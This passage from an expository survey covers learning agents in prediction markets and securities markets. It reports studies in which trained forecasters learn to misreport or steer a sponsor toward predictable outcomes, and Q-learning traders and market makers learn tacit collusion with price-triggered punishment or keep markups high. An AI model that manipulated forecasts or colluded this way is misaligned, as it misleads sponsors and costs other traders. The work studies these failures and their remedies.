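The agents learned by policy gradient. Each computed its reports as log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. It applied adjustable weights to the colors of the balls it had drawn and to the log-odds of the previous report, and added random noise to explore. A red ball is twice as likely to come from a red urn as from a blue one, so when an agent draws a red ball, the correct policy adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds for the urn it came from and leaves the other urn's unchanged.

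The agents learned this policy. In groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15, their final report came close to what Bayes' rule gives for all the balls together. The sponsor did as well with these groups as with a single agent that saw every ball. The single agent needed more training as the number of balls grew, but the groups did not. The sponsor still picked red urns less often than a perfect forecaster would, because it deliberately took the worse-looking urn in a tenth of the rounds.

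Wang and Pfeiffer then had the sponsor always pick the urn that looked better. A lone agent that had seen one ball could now profit by understating the urn it knew nothing about. In most runs it learned to report honestly, even though this earned less. In the others it learned to understate, but only after a red ball. A red ball makes its own urn look better, so slightly understating the other urn is enough to change the choice. After a blue ball, the agent has to understate the other urn by much more, and an understatement that doesn't change the choice only lowers its score. Policy-gradient training moves in small steps, so it rarely reaches an understatement that is large enough.

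With three agents, the first learned to overstate the probability that each urn was red and earned much more than the other two, which corrected its reports. The final forecasts were about as accurate as under the random rule. Much of the overstatement, which Wang and Pfeiffer describe as strategic, may be sensible forecasting, since the first agent is scored only on the urn that the sponsor picks. Suppose both urns have an even chance of being red, and a later agent will draw one ball from urn 1. The sponsor will pick urn 1 only if that ball is red, in which case the urn is red with probability 2/3. If the first agent expects the others to undo its exaggeration, it should therefore report 2/3 for urn 1 instead of 1/2.

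These were easy conditions for learning. There were only two urns, the correct policy was a simple weighted sum, and each agent reported once per round, so it could not bluff and then trade again. The rarer action had a probability of 10%, which multiplied its payments by ten. At 1%, the payments would have been far noisier and learning presumably slower. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that a search over all strategies might find manipulations that their training missed.

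### Traders who can change the event

A trader may also be able to change the event itself. Suppose an engineer can delay the bridge, and a contract that pays if the bridge is on time trades at 90 cents in an LMSR with *b* = 100. If he sells the contract down to 1 cent and then causes the delay, he makes $229.

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, analyze two traders who jointly determine the outcome. Alice and Bob each have a private signal, 0 or 1, and each vote 0 or 1 after trading ends. The contract pays the average vote in dollars, so it is worth nothing, 50 cents or $1. The price starts at 50 cents, and Alice trades first. Bob trades next, but with probability *π* he does not turn up to trade and votes according to his signal. Anyone who trades cares only about trading profit.

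If Alice buys, she will vote 1, because this raises the value of her shares. Bob can then vote with her and buy until the price reaches $1, or vote against her and push the price back to 50 cents. If she left the price at *p*, the first option earns him −*b* ln *p*, and the second earns him *b* ln 0.5 − (*b*/2) ln[*p*(1 − *p*)]. The two are equal at *p* = 0.8, and above that price he earns more by voting against her. With *b* = 100, Alice can therefore raise the price to 80 cents and make $47.00, and Bob makes $22.31 by voting with her. Together they make $69.31, the most the sponsor can lose. If she raised the price to 99 cents, he would vote against her and make $161 at her expense.

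There are two kinds of equilibrium. If Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice stops at his limit, the price that keeps him on her side, and they share the subsidy. If he probably won't trade, she forecasts his honest vote and sets the price at the contract's expected value. Sharing can be her better choice even when Bob is very unlikely to trade. Under the quadratic rule, where Bob's limit is 75 cents, an Alice who sees a 75% chance that his signal is 1 chooses to share whenever *π*, the probability that he doesn't trade, is below about 0.954. A 5% chance that he trades is therefore enough. She gives up little, because her honest forecast of the contract's value would be at most 87.5 cents.

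Chakraborty and Das call the shared-profit equilibrium collusive. It involves no punishment, since the game ends with the vote. Instead, Alice leaves Bob enough profit to make voting with her worthwhile. When Bob trades, the final price always matches the outcome, but his signal affects neither. The sponsor would see a perfect forecast, but would have paid for an outcome that the traders arranged.

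Traders in this model can vote either way without penalty, whereas an engineer who delays a bridge might lose his bonus. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) adds such consequences. Two employees, Alice and Bob, choose high or low effort in each of two weeks and trade on whether their project will succeed. Its chance of success is the weighted share of high efforts, with weight *ν* on Alice's and 1 − *ν* on Bob's. Each week of high effort raises or lowers an employee's payoff by *α*. The market uses a quadratic scoring rule with scores between −1 and 1.

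If high effort is rewarded and *α* is greater than both *ν*²/2 and (1 − *ν*)²/2, both employees always work hard and report a 100% chance of success. To see where the threshold comes from, suppose the price is correctly at 100% and Alice slacks off for a week. The chance of success falls by *ν*/2, and trading on that knowledge earns her 2(*ν*/2)² = *ν*²/2. With equal weights this is 0.125, so she works hard if the reward for a week's work is larger than that. If high effort is costly instead, both employees slack off and correctly report a 0% chance, provided that *ν* is also below 1/3. The market doesn't change how hard they work in either case.

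When effort has no cost or reward, however, Alice never works hard and Bob always does in the example that Di and colleagues work out, which has equal weights and an opening price of 75%. The project then has a 50% chance of success, but the final price is about 81%. Bob reports what he believes, but he is wrong because, in the model, he infers Alice's effort from her last report as if she had no reason to mislead him. The size of his error depends on this strong assumption about how he learns. Di and colleagues extended the result for rewarded effort to four weeks, but their simulations of longer projects were inconclusive.

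On real exchanges too, traders' incentive to change an event depends on how the profit compares with the cost. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over the next five minutes. A trader holding the contract could try to influence the outcome by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the close. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that net order flow on the crypto exchange Binance rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period, and that the price then partly reversed. When unusually large late orders went against an outcome that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that outcome failed to occur 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

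Dai and colleagues attribute profits of $8.2 million over two months to 821 accounts. They identified these accounts by their profits, so the total alone is weak evidence. The price reversals are better evidence, as are the changes that followed a new settlement rule. In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from August 14 the average covered the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much, and late orders against the favored side no longer won more often than usual. Dai and colleagues do not establish whether the traders were people, fixed programs or learning agents.

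### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecaster may be able to influence an outcome without a vote or an order in another market if people react to the forecast itself. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and the true chance is 30% plus half of the published figure. A published forecast of 60% is then correct, because 30% plus half of 60% is 60%. A forecast that is correct once published is called a fixed point.

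If the newspaper pays its forecaster $1 minus the squared error, a forecast of 60% earns an average of 76 cents. A forecast of 100% raises the chance of a run to 80% and earns an average of 80 cents. The forecaster therefore does best to say that a run is certain, even though this overstates the chance by 20 percentage points. Strictly proper rules reward honest forecasts more when the outcome is more predictable, so a forecaster with influence has a reason to make it more predictable. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) demonstrated this incentive in an earlier model of yes-or-no questions.

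Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper rule in some cases pays best for a forecast that is not a fixed point, meaning one that is still accurate after people react to it. This can happen even where there is only one fixed point. If the reaction to forecasts varies smoothly and at random, the best-paid forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome no chance at all. For yes-or-no questions, they also construct rules that keep the error as small as the sponsor likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules are impractical because the stakes have to grow exponentially along the probability scale, so a mistake near 67% might cost vastly more than the same mistake near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily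 small.

Changing how the forecaster learns works better. Suppose the newspaper trains a model on what happened after its last forecast, and treats those results as fixed. If the model's first forecast is 100%, runs follow 80% of the time, so its next forecast is 80%, then 70%, 65% and so on toward 60%. This training never rewards the model for changing the outcome. A policy-gradient learner scored on live results would be rewarded for that, and could learn to announce 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in it. A thin subsidized market dominated by one agent lacks this protection.

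Another solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. The forecast can then change the outcome only by changing the action, which brings back the problem of the two contractors. Hudson solves it without a lottery by using at least two forecasters with the same information. Each receives her own score minus the average score of the others, and the sponsor takes the action that received the most favorable forecast from any of them. If one forecaster understates contractor A's chance as 0.50 while the other reports 0.80, the sponsor still hires A, and the first expects to lose 0.19 to the second. If she exaggerates B's chance to 0.90, the sponsor hires B, but she expects to lose 0.31.

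The payments always sum to zero, so nobody benefits from steering the sponsor toward an action that is easier to predict. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the sponsor takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for the other actions may be somewhat wrong. Each forecaster expects to earn nothing in equilibrium, so a sponsor would have to pay separately for costly research. That need matters less when the score is only used to train a model.

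Hudson tested the rule on models that forecast the results of eight possible actions in a simulated environment. The training calculated directly how a change in each forecast would affect the sponsor's choice. Under an ordinary score, the models learned to steer the sponsor toward predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but their accuracy across all actions fell and the sponsor's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum score, accuracy and the sponsor's results both kept rising. It also removed most of this steering from models that had already learned it.

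Wang and Pfeiffer's lone agents mostly stayed honest under a rule that rewarded lying. Much of the difference from Hudson's results probably comes from the training method. Hudson's models received the exact slope of the reward for manipulation, whereas Wang and Pfeiffer's agents had to discover that reward by trial and error. Hudson's proof assumes that all forecasters know the same things. In the experiments, two randomly altered versions of one model gave different forecasts and still learned not to manipulate, but nobody has proved the result for traders with different private information.

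## Learning traders with private information

In an LMSR, each purchase raises the price of later shares only, so a trader keeps buying until the price reaches what she thinks a share is worth. Other market makers collect everybody's orders and fill them all at a single price. A larger order raises the price of every share in it, so an informed trader earns more by holding back, ordering too few shares to bring the price up to her estimate. Two traders with the same information earn even more if both hold back further, although each is then tempted to order more and reduce the other's profit. In simulations of such a market, Q-learning agents learn to hold back. Under some conditions they punish a partner who stops holding back, but under most they hold back only because of a flaw in how they learn.

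### The Kyle market

The standard model of this kind of trading comes from a 1985 paper by Albert Kyle. Every period has a new asset, and *v* is the difference between its true value and the value the public expects. Each informed trader learns *v* and submits an order *x*, which is negative for a sale. Noise traders submit a random order *u* that averages zero. The market maker sees only the total order flow *y*, so it cannot tell which orders are informed. It fills them all at the price *p* = *λy*, which is also measured from the value the public expects. The asset then pays out, and an informed trader makes a profit of (*v* − *p*)*x*.

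The number *λ* is the price impact of an order. A maker that wants to break even sets *λ* so that *λy* is the best estimate of *v* given the order flow. More noise makes an order less informative, so *λ* can be lower.

Suppose *λ* is fixed. A lone informed trader who orders *x* expects a profit of (*v* − *λx*)*x*, which is largest when *x* = *v*/(2*λ*). That order moves the price halfway to the true value on average. With two informed traders, each one's best order depends on the other's. At the Nash benchmark, each orders *v*/(3*λ*), and together they move the price two-thirds of the way on average. A cartel of the two would split the lone trader's order, so each would order *v*/(4*λ*).

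Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate these benchmarks for a market in which *v* and the noise order both have a standard deviation of 1. A maker facing two competing traders then breaks even with a *λ* of about 0.47. If it keeps that value whatever the traders do, the same formulas give these results:

| | Order per unit of value | Average profit | Average price movement toward the true value |
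|---|---|---|---|
| Both at Nash | 0.71 each | 0.236 each | 67% |
| Both in the cartel | 0.53 each | 0.265 each | 50% |
| One leaves the cartel | 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.298 and 0.199 | 62.5% |

The cartel earns 9/8 of the Nash profit. A member that deviates earns an eighth more than its cartel profit for one period, while its partner earns a quarter less. If the partner responds by trading at the Nash level forever, deviating is unprofitable for a trader that gives the next period's profit a weight of more than 0.53.

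In the case of the bridge, suppose the contract starts at 50 cents and both traders know that the bridge will open. The price would rise to about 83 cents on average if they compete and to 75 cents if they form a cartel. (A linear rule can also push the price above $1, which a real market would have to prevent.)

### Q-learners as speculators

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders with Q-learning agents. It also adds "information-insensitive" investors, who ignore news about the asset, buying when its price is below the long-run average and selling when it is above. These might be retail traders who follow price charts, or pension funds that want a hedge. The market maker in this version tries to avoid holding a large position as well as setting a wrong price. If there are many information-insensitive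 investors, it mostly sets the price at which they will take the other side of the orders. If there are few, it sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value, as in Kyle's model. It doesn't know the right pricing formula in advance, so it keeps re-estimating it from the last 10,000 periods.

The main experiments had two agents. Each saw the current asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. It then chose one of 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the Nash order. The combinations of observations and order sizes make a table of 46,500 entries. The agents put a weight of 0.95 on the next period's profit. They never saw each other's orders and had no information about how the market worked.

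During training, random exploration alone made an agent try each order about 1.3 million times. A session ended only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, which needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade per second, that would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years.

The agents earned more than the Nash profit at every level of noise. In a market with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, they earned about 10% more than the Nash profit, a gain equal to about 75% of the difference between the Nash and cartel profits. As Dou and colleagues increased the noise, this share first fell and then rose again, because the agents were limiting their trades for a different reason.

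### Punishment triggered by the price

Traders who can't see each other's orders can still watch the price. In a theory that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, the members of a cartel hold back as long as the price stays in the range they would expect if everyone held back. If it leaves that range, they compete hard for a while. They can't tell whether somebody deviated or the price moved by chance, so they sometimes punish each other when nobody has deviated.

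With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, nearly all the sessions ended in this behavior. Dou and colleagues tested it by adding an unexpected noise order after training, which moved the price against the agents. When the extra order was only 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both agents traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts in all three cases, and reacted more weakly one period later. The response works like a trigger because its size depends on whether the price has crossed a threshold and hardly at all on how far.

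When one agent was then forced to order more for a single period, it gained and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In the most convincing test, the agents could no longer see the previous price. This punishment disappeared, and their extra profit fell to zero.

Q-learners cannot reason about a rival's motives, so they must arrive at this pattern through trial and error. While they are still exploring, aggressive orders look best, so both agents trade aggressively at first. This is unprofitable, and their estimates of the value of aggressive orders fall. Eventually, cautious orders have the higher estimated value after moderate price movements. Both agents then trade cautiously after such movements, which keeps the next movement moderate, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large price movement, aggressive orders still have the higher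 estimated value, and they serve as the punishment.

The mechanism fails if the price reveals too little about the agents' orders. This happens when there is a lot of noise, or when there are too few information-insensitive investors, even if there is little noise. Dou and colleagues prove that in either case no equilibrium of this kind exists for fully rational traders. In Kyle's original market, informed traders have to hide among the noise traders, so they order less when there is less noise, and the price stays just as hard to interpret. Tran and Yu calculate that when *v* is 1, a trader that leaves the cartel shifts the order flow by only about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, so a trigger sensitive enough to detect the shift would constantly go off by accident.

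### Good orders abandoned after bad luck

In those two cases, the agents still earned more than the Nash profit. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning bias, in which a learner permanently abandons a good action because early random losses made it look bad.

Underestimates of an order's profit last much longer than overestimates, because the agent learns about an order only by placing it. Suppose a large order is equally likely to earn 110 or lose 90, for an average profit of 10, while a small order always earns 9. The agent maximizes only current-period profit, has a learning rate of 0.15 and starts with the correct estimates. If the first large order loses 90, the agent's estimate for large orders falls to 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5. The agent switches to small orders, and the estimate stays at −5 unless random exploration leads it to place another large order. If the first large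 order earns 110 instead, the estimate rises to 25, but the agent keeps placing large orders and further results correct the estimate.

Unlucky prices hurt large orders most, because the loss grows with the size of the order. The agents end up acting as if they were risk-averse, although their payoff includes no penalty for risk. Because both agents stop placing large orders, both get a better price, much as members of a cartel would.

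When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to order more in a noisy market, it gained and the other lost, but neither changed its behavior afterwards. Raising the weight agents put on future profit from 0.05 to 0.95 increased collusive profits in the market with little noise, where collusion depends on agents caring about future punishment, but made almost no difference in the noisy one. Dou and colleagues also report in an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, that profits from the bias grow with the learning rate, because an agent that gives recent results more weight forgets earlier ones faster.

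### Effects on the price and on other traders

Whatever the mechanism, when the agents held back more, their profits were higher, prices were less informative, liquidity was lower and mispricing was greater. Dou and colleagues measured how informative prices were by comparing the variance of informed orders with that of noise orders. They measured liquidity by how little a noise order changed the position the market maker had to take, and mispricing by the gap between the average price and the true value. As the number of agents rose from two to nine, their share of the cartel's extra profit fell and all three measures improved, although with little noise the share began to fall only once there were about four agents.

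Who paid for the agents' profits depended on the market. The table gives average profits per period. Competing traders would also have earned most of the agents' profits. The maker roughly broke even in every case.

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Information-insensitive investors | Profit of each agent | Profit of those investors | Profit of noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Many | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
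| 100 | Many | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | Many | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |
| 2 | Few | 0.54 | About 0 | −1.08 |

At the highest noise level, the information-insensitive investors also made money, because they trade against price movements and most of those movements were noise.

### Whether to call it collusion

Dou and colleagues call both mechanisms collusion. By their definition, traders collude if they earn more than in the Nash equilibrium and each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by deviating. The second condition adds little, because two traders who both order less than in the Nash equilibrium can always gain by deviating. The definition therefore comes close to equating collusion with high profits, and it requires no enforcement. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the over-pruning case may not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues, whose pricing programs punished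 deviations, use the term.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" altogether. He counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in a paper whose abstract says there was no agreement, communication or intent. He argues that collusion means having a secret agreement, so there can be no collusion without an agreement.

Dou and colleagues defined collusion by behavior because antitrust enforcers currently look for communication or shared intent and would miss these agents, even if other traders lose just as much. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators are meant to protect competition and market efficiency as well as stability. The price-trigger behavior is tacit collusion in the economists' sense, which requires no agreement, though Brown is right about the everyday meaning of "collusion". The over-pruning behavior is not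 tacit collusion, because an agent that deviated would not lose anything later as a result.

A regulator could prevent price-trigger punishment by limiting what the agents remember, but Dou and colleagues warn that this may worsen the over-pruning bias. A better learning algorithm would reduce the bias, but could also make the agents better at learning to punish.

Yang (2025), the paper's discussant at a workshop, raised more practical doubts in slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Yang asked whether anyone really trains trading agents offline for so long, and whether there are enough observations to do so when market conditions keep changing. Dou and colleagues reply to a similar concern by noting that hedge funds often train such agents in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Simulations could supply the billions of periods,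 but one with fixed conditions can still teach an agent habits that don't suit the real market.

Yang also asked whether agents that behave as a theory predicts have "truly" learned its principles. He found the Q-learners' caution more convincing because it also appears in other settings, such as his own simulations of currency crises, where Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often than the theory predicts.

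### A re-test with forced deviations

In a re-test published in October 2026, Tran and Yu trained pairs of Q-learners in Kyle's original market, without information-insensitive investors, and let the market maker re-estimate its price rule. The noise orders had the same standard deviation as the asset's value. After training, they copied each market, forced one agent in the copy to place its most profitable order for one period, and compared what its rival did in the copy and the original.

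Across 600 markets, the agents closed 0.86 of the gap between the Nash and cartel order sizes, so their orders were fairly close to a cartel's. But when one agent deviated, its rival did not react, and the deviator gained 23% of a period's Nash profit. Agents that put no weight on future profit held back even more, at 1.24 on the same measure, where 1 is the cartel benchmark. Fear of punishment can't explain their restraint, because punishment would only reduce future profit.

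Tran and Yu then changed only how the agents learned. With counterfactual updates, an agent revises its estimates for all the orders it could have placed in a period, including those it did not place, so it keeps evaluating a large order even after one bad result. The gap disappeared, and the agents traded slightly more than at Nash (−0.10).

The bias also appeared in a single Q-learner that traded alone against a fixed price rule, with current profit as its only objective. It ordered too little, by about 0.91 times the square root of its learning rate. At the rate of 0.15 used in the main re-test, it would order about 0.65 per unit of value, when the best order is 1. With counterfactual updates, it learned the best order. Because a lone trader has nobody to collude with, this is strong evidence that the low orders come from the learning method.

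The re-test is less clear about price-trigger punishment. In a market like the one where Dou and colleagues found it, with a tenth of the noise, the rival did order more after a deviation, and agents that put no weight on the future did not. But the increase was only 0.41 per unit of value, compared with the roughly 167 each agent would order at Nash, judging by the Nash profit in that market. The deviation still gained about 1% of a period's Nash profit, so the response doesn't count as enforcement.

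Dou and colleagues had found that their agents were close to an equilibrium in which no small deviation is profitable. Differences in training might explain the conflicting results. Tran and Yu used a learning rate 15 times as high and trained their Q-learners for millions of periods, whereas the original sessions lasted at least 20 million. The punishment may depend on long training at a low learning rate. Both teams found the same behavior in the noisier markets and disagree only about what to call it.

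### When the sponsor is the market maker

In these experiments the maker adjusted its price rule to the traders it faced, and so passed the cost of their restraint on to others. A sponsor's program may not adjust. Suppose it fills all the orders in a period at one price and keeps the *λ* of about 0.47 that breaks even against competing traders. The formulas for the Kyle market then give these averages per period:

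| | Profit of each informed trader | Profit of noise traders | Profit of the maker | Mean squared error of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.236 | −0.471 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cartel, fixed price rule | 0.265 | −0.471 | −0.059 | 0.47 |
| Cartel, re-estimated price rule | 0.250 | −0.500 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the maker's rule is fixed, the noise traders lose the same amount whether or not the informed traders hold back. The cartel's extra profit therefore comes entirely from the maker, as Tran and Yu also note. Here the maker is the sponsor, who pays more for a price whose squared error is over 40% larger. If the maker re-estimates its rule, the noise traders bear the cost instead, because the price impact rises to 0.50. On a question that stays open for many periods, restrained trading would also bring information into the price more slowly, although the assets in these experiments lasted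 only one period.

A fixed rule may also make punishment easier to learn. Price-trigger punishment appeared when there were many information-insensitive investors and few noise traders. A program that never adjusts *λ* sets prices much as the maker does under the first condition, since in both cases the price impact hardly depends on how much the traders know. An obscure question would meet the second condition because it attracts few noise traders, so the price would reveal the informed traders' orders fairly well. The agents would also have to meet repeatedly, as they might if a sponsor ran a similar question every day. Nobody has tested this combination, and both papers assume that the informed traders know the asset's value exactly, which is rarely true in forecasting.

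Traders in an LMSR market have no such reason to hold back, because a coalition of all the traders earns the most when the final price reflects everything they know. Over-pruning might still affect them. An order that moves the price from 50 to 80 cents can lose almost twice as much as it can make, and a Q-learner could abandon it after a few early losses and settle on a smaller order. The sponsor would then get a less accurate price but expect to pay less for it. Under the fixed linear rule, by contrast, a sponsor facing a cartel pays more.

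An agent's developer could probably remove the bias in an LMSR quite easily by using counterfactual updates. These require the agent to know what its other possible orders would have earned, which it can calculate once the event has been decided because the LMSR's price formula is public. If only one trader corrected the bias, it would gain at the expense of the others. But in the March version of their paper, Dou and colleagues let agents learn their own learning rate as well as their orders, and the agents often settled on cruder learning even though either one could have gained by improving alone.

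## Learning market makers

In the last section, the market maker followed a pricing formula and mostly tried to break even. A firm that quotes prices on an exchange wants to make a profit, and its program can learn what to charge by trial and error, just as the traders learned what to order. If two such market makers compete for the same customers, each should undercut the other until neither makes a profit. In simulations, they stop undercutting each other well before that, and their markups are highest when their profits are most random.

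### Two makers and a client

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) turns the Glosten–Milgrom account of the spread into a game for learning agents. In each round, a client wants to buy one share of an asset that is worth 4 or 0 with equal probability. Two market makers who do not know the asset's value each post a price at the same time. The client buys at the lower price if it is no higher than her valuation, and the makers split the sale if their prices are equal. Her valuation is the asset's true value plus a private element, such as a need to hedge, that is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 5. Everyone then learns the asset's value, and the next round has a new client and a new asset.

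The makers face adverse selection because the client is more likely to buy when the asset is worth 4. Suppose a maker asks 2, the asset's average value. The client buys with a probability of 65.5% if the asset is worth 4 and 34.5% if it is worth nothing. The average share sold is therefore worth

4 × 0.655 / (0.655 + 0.345) = 2.62

and the maker loses 0.62 on it. If the maker asks 2.62 instead, the two probabilities fall to 60.9% and 30.0%, and the average share sold is worth 2.68. At a price of 2.68, the average share sold is still worth 2.68, so the maker breaks even. This is the competitive price. At any price noticeably above it, either maker could take the whole sale by asking slightly less, so two makers should be enough to bring the price down to this level. (Prices in the experiments moved in steps of 0.1, which allows an equilibrium at 2.8.)

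Colliard and colleagues also ran a version without adverse selection, in which the client's valuation had the same distribution but was unrelated to the asset's value. A sale was just as likely as before at every price, but the average share sold was worth only 2, so the competitive price was 2.

### Prices that stop falling

Each maker used Q-learning with one table entry for each of 139 prices, from 1.1 to 14.9. It received only its own profit as feedback and had no information about the client, the asset or its rival. The learning rate was 0.01. Random exploration became rarer over time. Each maker explored about 12,500 times, or about 90 times per price. Each session had a million clients, and each experiment had 1,000 sessions.

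In every session of the main experiment, the two makers ended up at the same price, which was above the competitive price and averaged 4.97. Prices fell over roughly the first 20,000 clients and then leveled off. When both makers ask 5, each can expect to earn 0.30 per client. A maker that cut its price to 4.9 would take the whole sale and could expect 0.59, but the makers did not learn this.

This cannot be tacit collusion, because the market makers could not respond to past prices and so could not punish a rival. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, programs without memory earned close to competitive profits, but demand there followed a fixed formula, whereas here both the sale and the asset's value were random.

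The market makers learned to protect themselves from adverse selection. They asked higher prices when it was present, and those prices covered its cost in every setting that Colliard and colleagues tried. But the increase was smaller than the cost of adverse selection, so they earned less per share sold than makers who did not face it.

### Noise and the markup

A maker that asks 4.9 when its rival asks 5 earns nothing from about 70% of clients, 0.9 from another 21%, and 4.9 from the remaining 8%, who buy a share that turns out to be worthless. Two-thirds of its average profit comes from this last group, so after a few dozen trials its estimate of that average depends heavily on how many such clients arrived. While prices are high, the gain from undercutting is large enough for the makers to detect despite the noise. As prices fall, the gain shrinks and the makers explore less, until they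 no longer discover it. This resembles the over-pruning bias that made traders abandon large orders.

Other experiments support this explanation. When one maker always asked 5, the other's average preferred price reached 4.9 after about 46,000 clients, so part of the difficulty is that the rival's price normally keeps changing. Markups also fell gradually as the number of makers rose from two to ten, although in theory the third maker should make no difference. When ten makers share a sale at 5, each expects only 0.06, so the gain from undercutting is much easier to detect.

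The learning makers depart most clearly from theory when the private element in clients' valuations varies more. A purchase then reveals less about the asset, so the competitive price falls, from 2.68 to 2.36 when the element's standard deviation rises from 5 to 9. The learning makers instead raised their prices, because their profits had become noisier. A risk-neutral maker that knew its average profit at each price would ignore this noise.

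Colliard and colleagues explain the effect of adverse selection in the same way. When a maker charges 4.9 against a rival's 5, the variance of its profit is 2.93 without adverse selection and 1.81 with it. But removing adverse selection also raises the average gain from undercutting from 0.29 to 0.42, which should make undercutting easier to learn. They conclude that the noise matters more because markups were higher without adverse selection. This part of the explanation is less secure because it relies on the result it is meant to explain.

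More exploration would lower prices, but a firm may have little reason to choose it. Colliard and colleagues let one market maker use different learning and exploration rates and found no alternative that significantly raised its total profit. If that maker learns to undercut its rival, it takes all the sales until the rival learns that its old price is unprofitable and cuts its price too. Both then earn less. The rival is only responding to its own lost profit, but its response discourages a firm from choosing software that undercuts, much as a deliberate punishment would.

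### Changes between versions and a counterexample

The main result has stayed the same across several versions of the paper, but its presentation has changed. Colliard's abstract for a June 2022 seminar also reported that a lone maker charged less than the monopoly price, which the 2025 version omits. The introduction to the October 2022 version centered on tacit collusion. The 2025 version rules out tacit collusion and attributes the markup to noisy feedback. The paper has since appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies*. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary by the researchers, reports that prices were sometimes almost twice the competitive level and that the makers might need billions of trades to become more competitive. In *Discussion on “Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets”*, a set of slides about the paper, Yang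 (2025) still used "collusion" for any profit above zero.

The result also depends on the makers knowing little about the market. Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks (2025), in *Algorithmic Market Making*, found prices above the competitive level with ordinary Q-learning. When they gave the makers some information about market prices and built in the fact that the maker with the best price gets all the trade, the makers set competitive prices. Tran and Yu's counterfactual updates helped traders in a similar way. Any trading firm knows that the best price wins, so a markup that depends on not knowing this may reflect basic Q-learning more than the programs firms would use.

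### Coarse and fine price grids

Exchanges allow prices only in fixed steps, called ticks, and a large tick can keep prices above a contract's value even when the market makers have nothing left to learn. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents and one customer will buy it from the cheaper of two makers. If both ask 60 cents, each has an even chance of the sale and expects to earn 5 cents. With a 5-cent tick, a maker that cuts its price to 55 cents also earns 5 cents, so neither has a reason to cut. With a 1-cent tick, a maker could cut its price to 59 cents and earn 9 cents, and undercutting remains profitable until the price reaches 52 cents.

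Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, used deterministic differential equations to approximate the random interaction of learning algorithms and show where learning leads in the long run. For symmetric two-player games, they proved that many learning algorithms converge to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In their market-making game, a large tick hindered competition. A smaller tick lowered customers' trading costs, but the makers took longer to converge. Cartea and colleagues say that the makers "tacitly collude", but they seem to mean only that profits are high, since a single-round equilibrium needs no punishment to sustain it, as the 5-cent example shows.

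Colliard and colleagues found that a smaller tick can raise trading costs. When they reduced the tick from 1 to 0.1, the average spread widened, and a further reduction to 0.01 narrowed it only slightly. A smaller tick makes undercutting more profitable, but it also gives the makers more prices to test. They explored each of 13 prices about 960 times with a tick of 1, but each of 1,399 prices only about nine times with a tick of 0.01. When the researchers adjusted exploration so that the makers tried every price equally often, smaller ticks did narrow the spread.

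Both papers therefore find that a finer grid slows learning. They differ on what customers pay, probably because the differential equations model learning to its end, whereas Colliard and colleagues measured prices after exploration had nearly stopped. The games also differ, since the makers in the tick-size study sold slightly different products and faced no adverse selection. An exchange that reduces its tick can't assume spreads will narrow unless firms also retrain their programs.

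### The Bayesian Market Maker

These makers traded ordinary securities, but *A Bayesian Market Maker* (Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2012) presents an adaptive maker designed specifically for prediction markets. It learns what the contract is worth by treating each order as evidence, and sets its prices with a formula meant to break even on average rather than by learning which prices are profitable.

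The maker represents its belief about the contract's value as a normal distribution and assumes each trader has a noisy estimate of that value. It sets its asking price equal to the contract's average value given that the trader's estimate is above that price, which is the same break-even condition as in the game with two makers. If the trader buys, her estimate must be above the asking price, so the maker raises its own estimate. If she asks for a buying quote but declines it, her estimate probably lies between the maker's estimate and the quoted price. Each response makes the maker more certain, so it narrows its spread and changes its estimate less after the next order.

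An LMSR with a fixed *b* does not give its current price more weight as trades accumulate. With *b* = 125, an order for 20 shares moves a price of 50 cents to 54, however many people have already traded. If traders keep disagreeing, the price keeps moving back and forth between their estimates.

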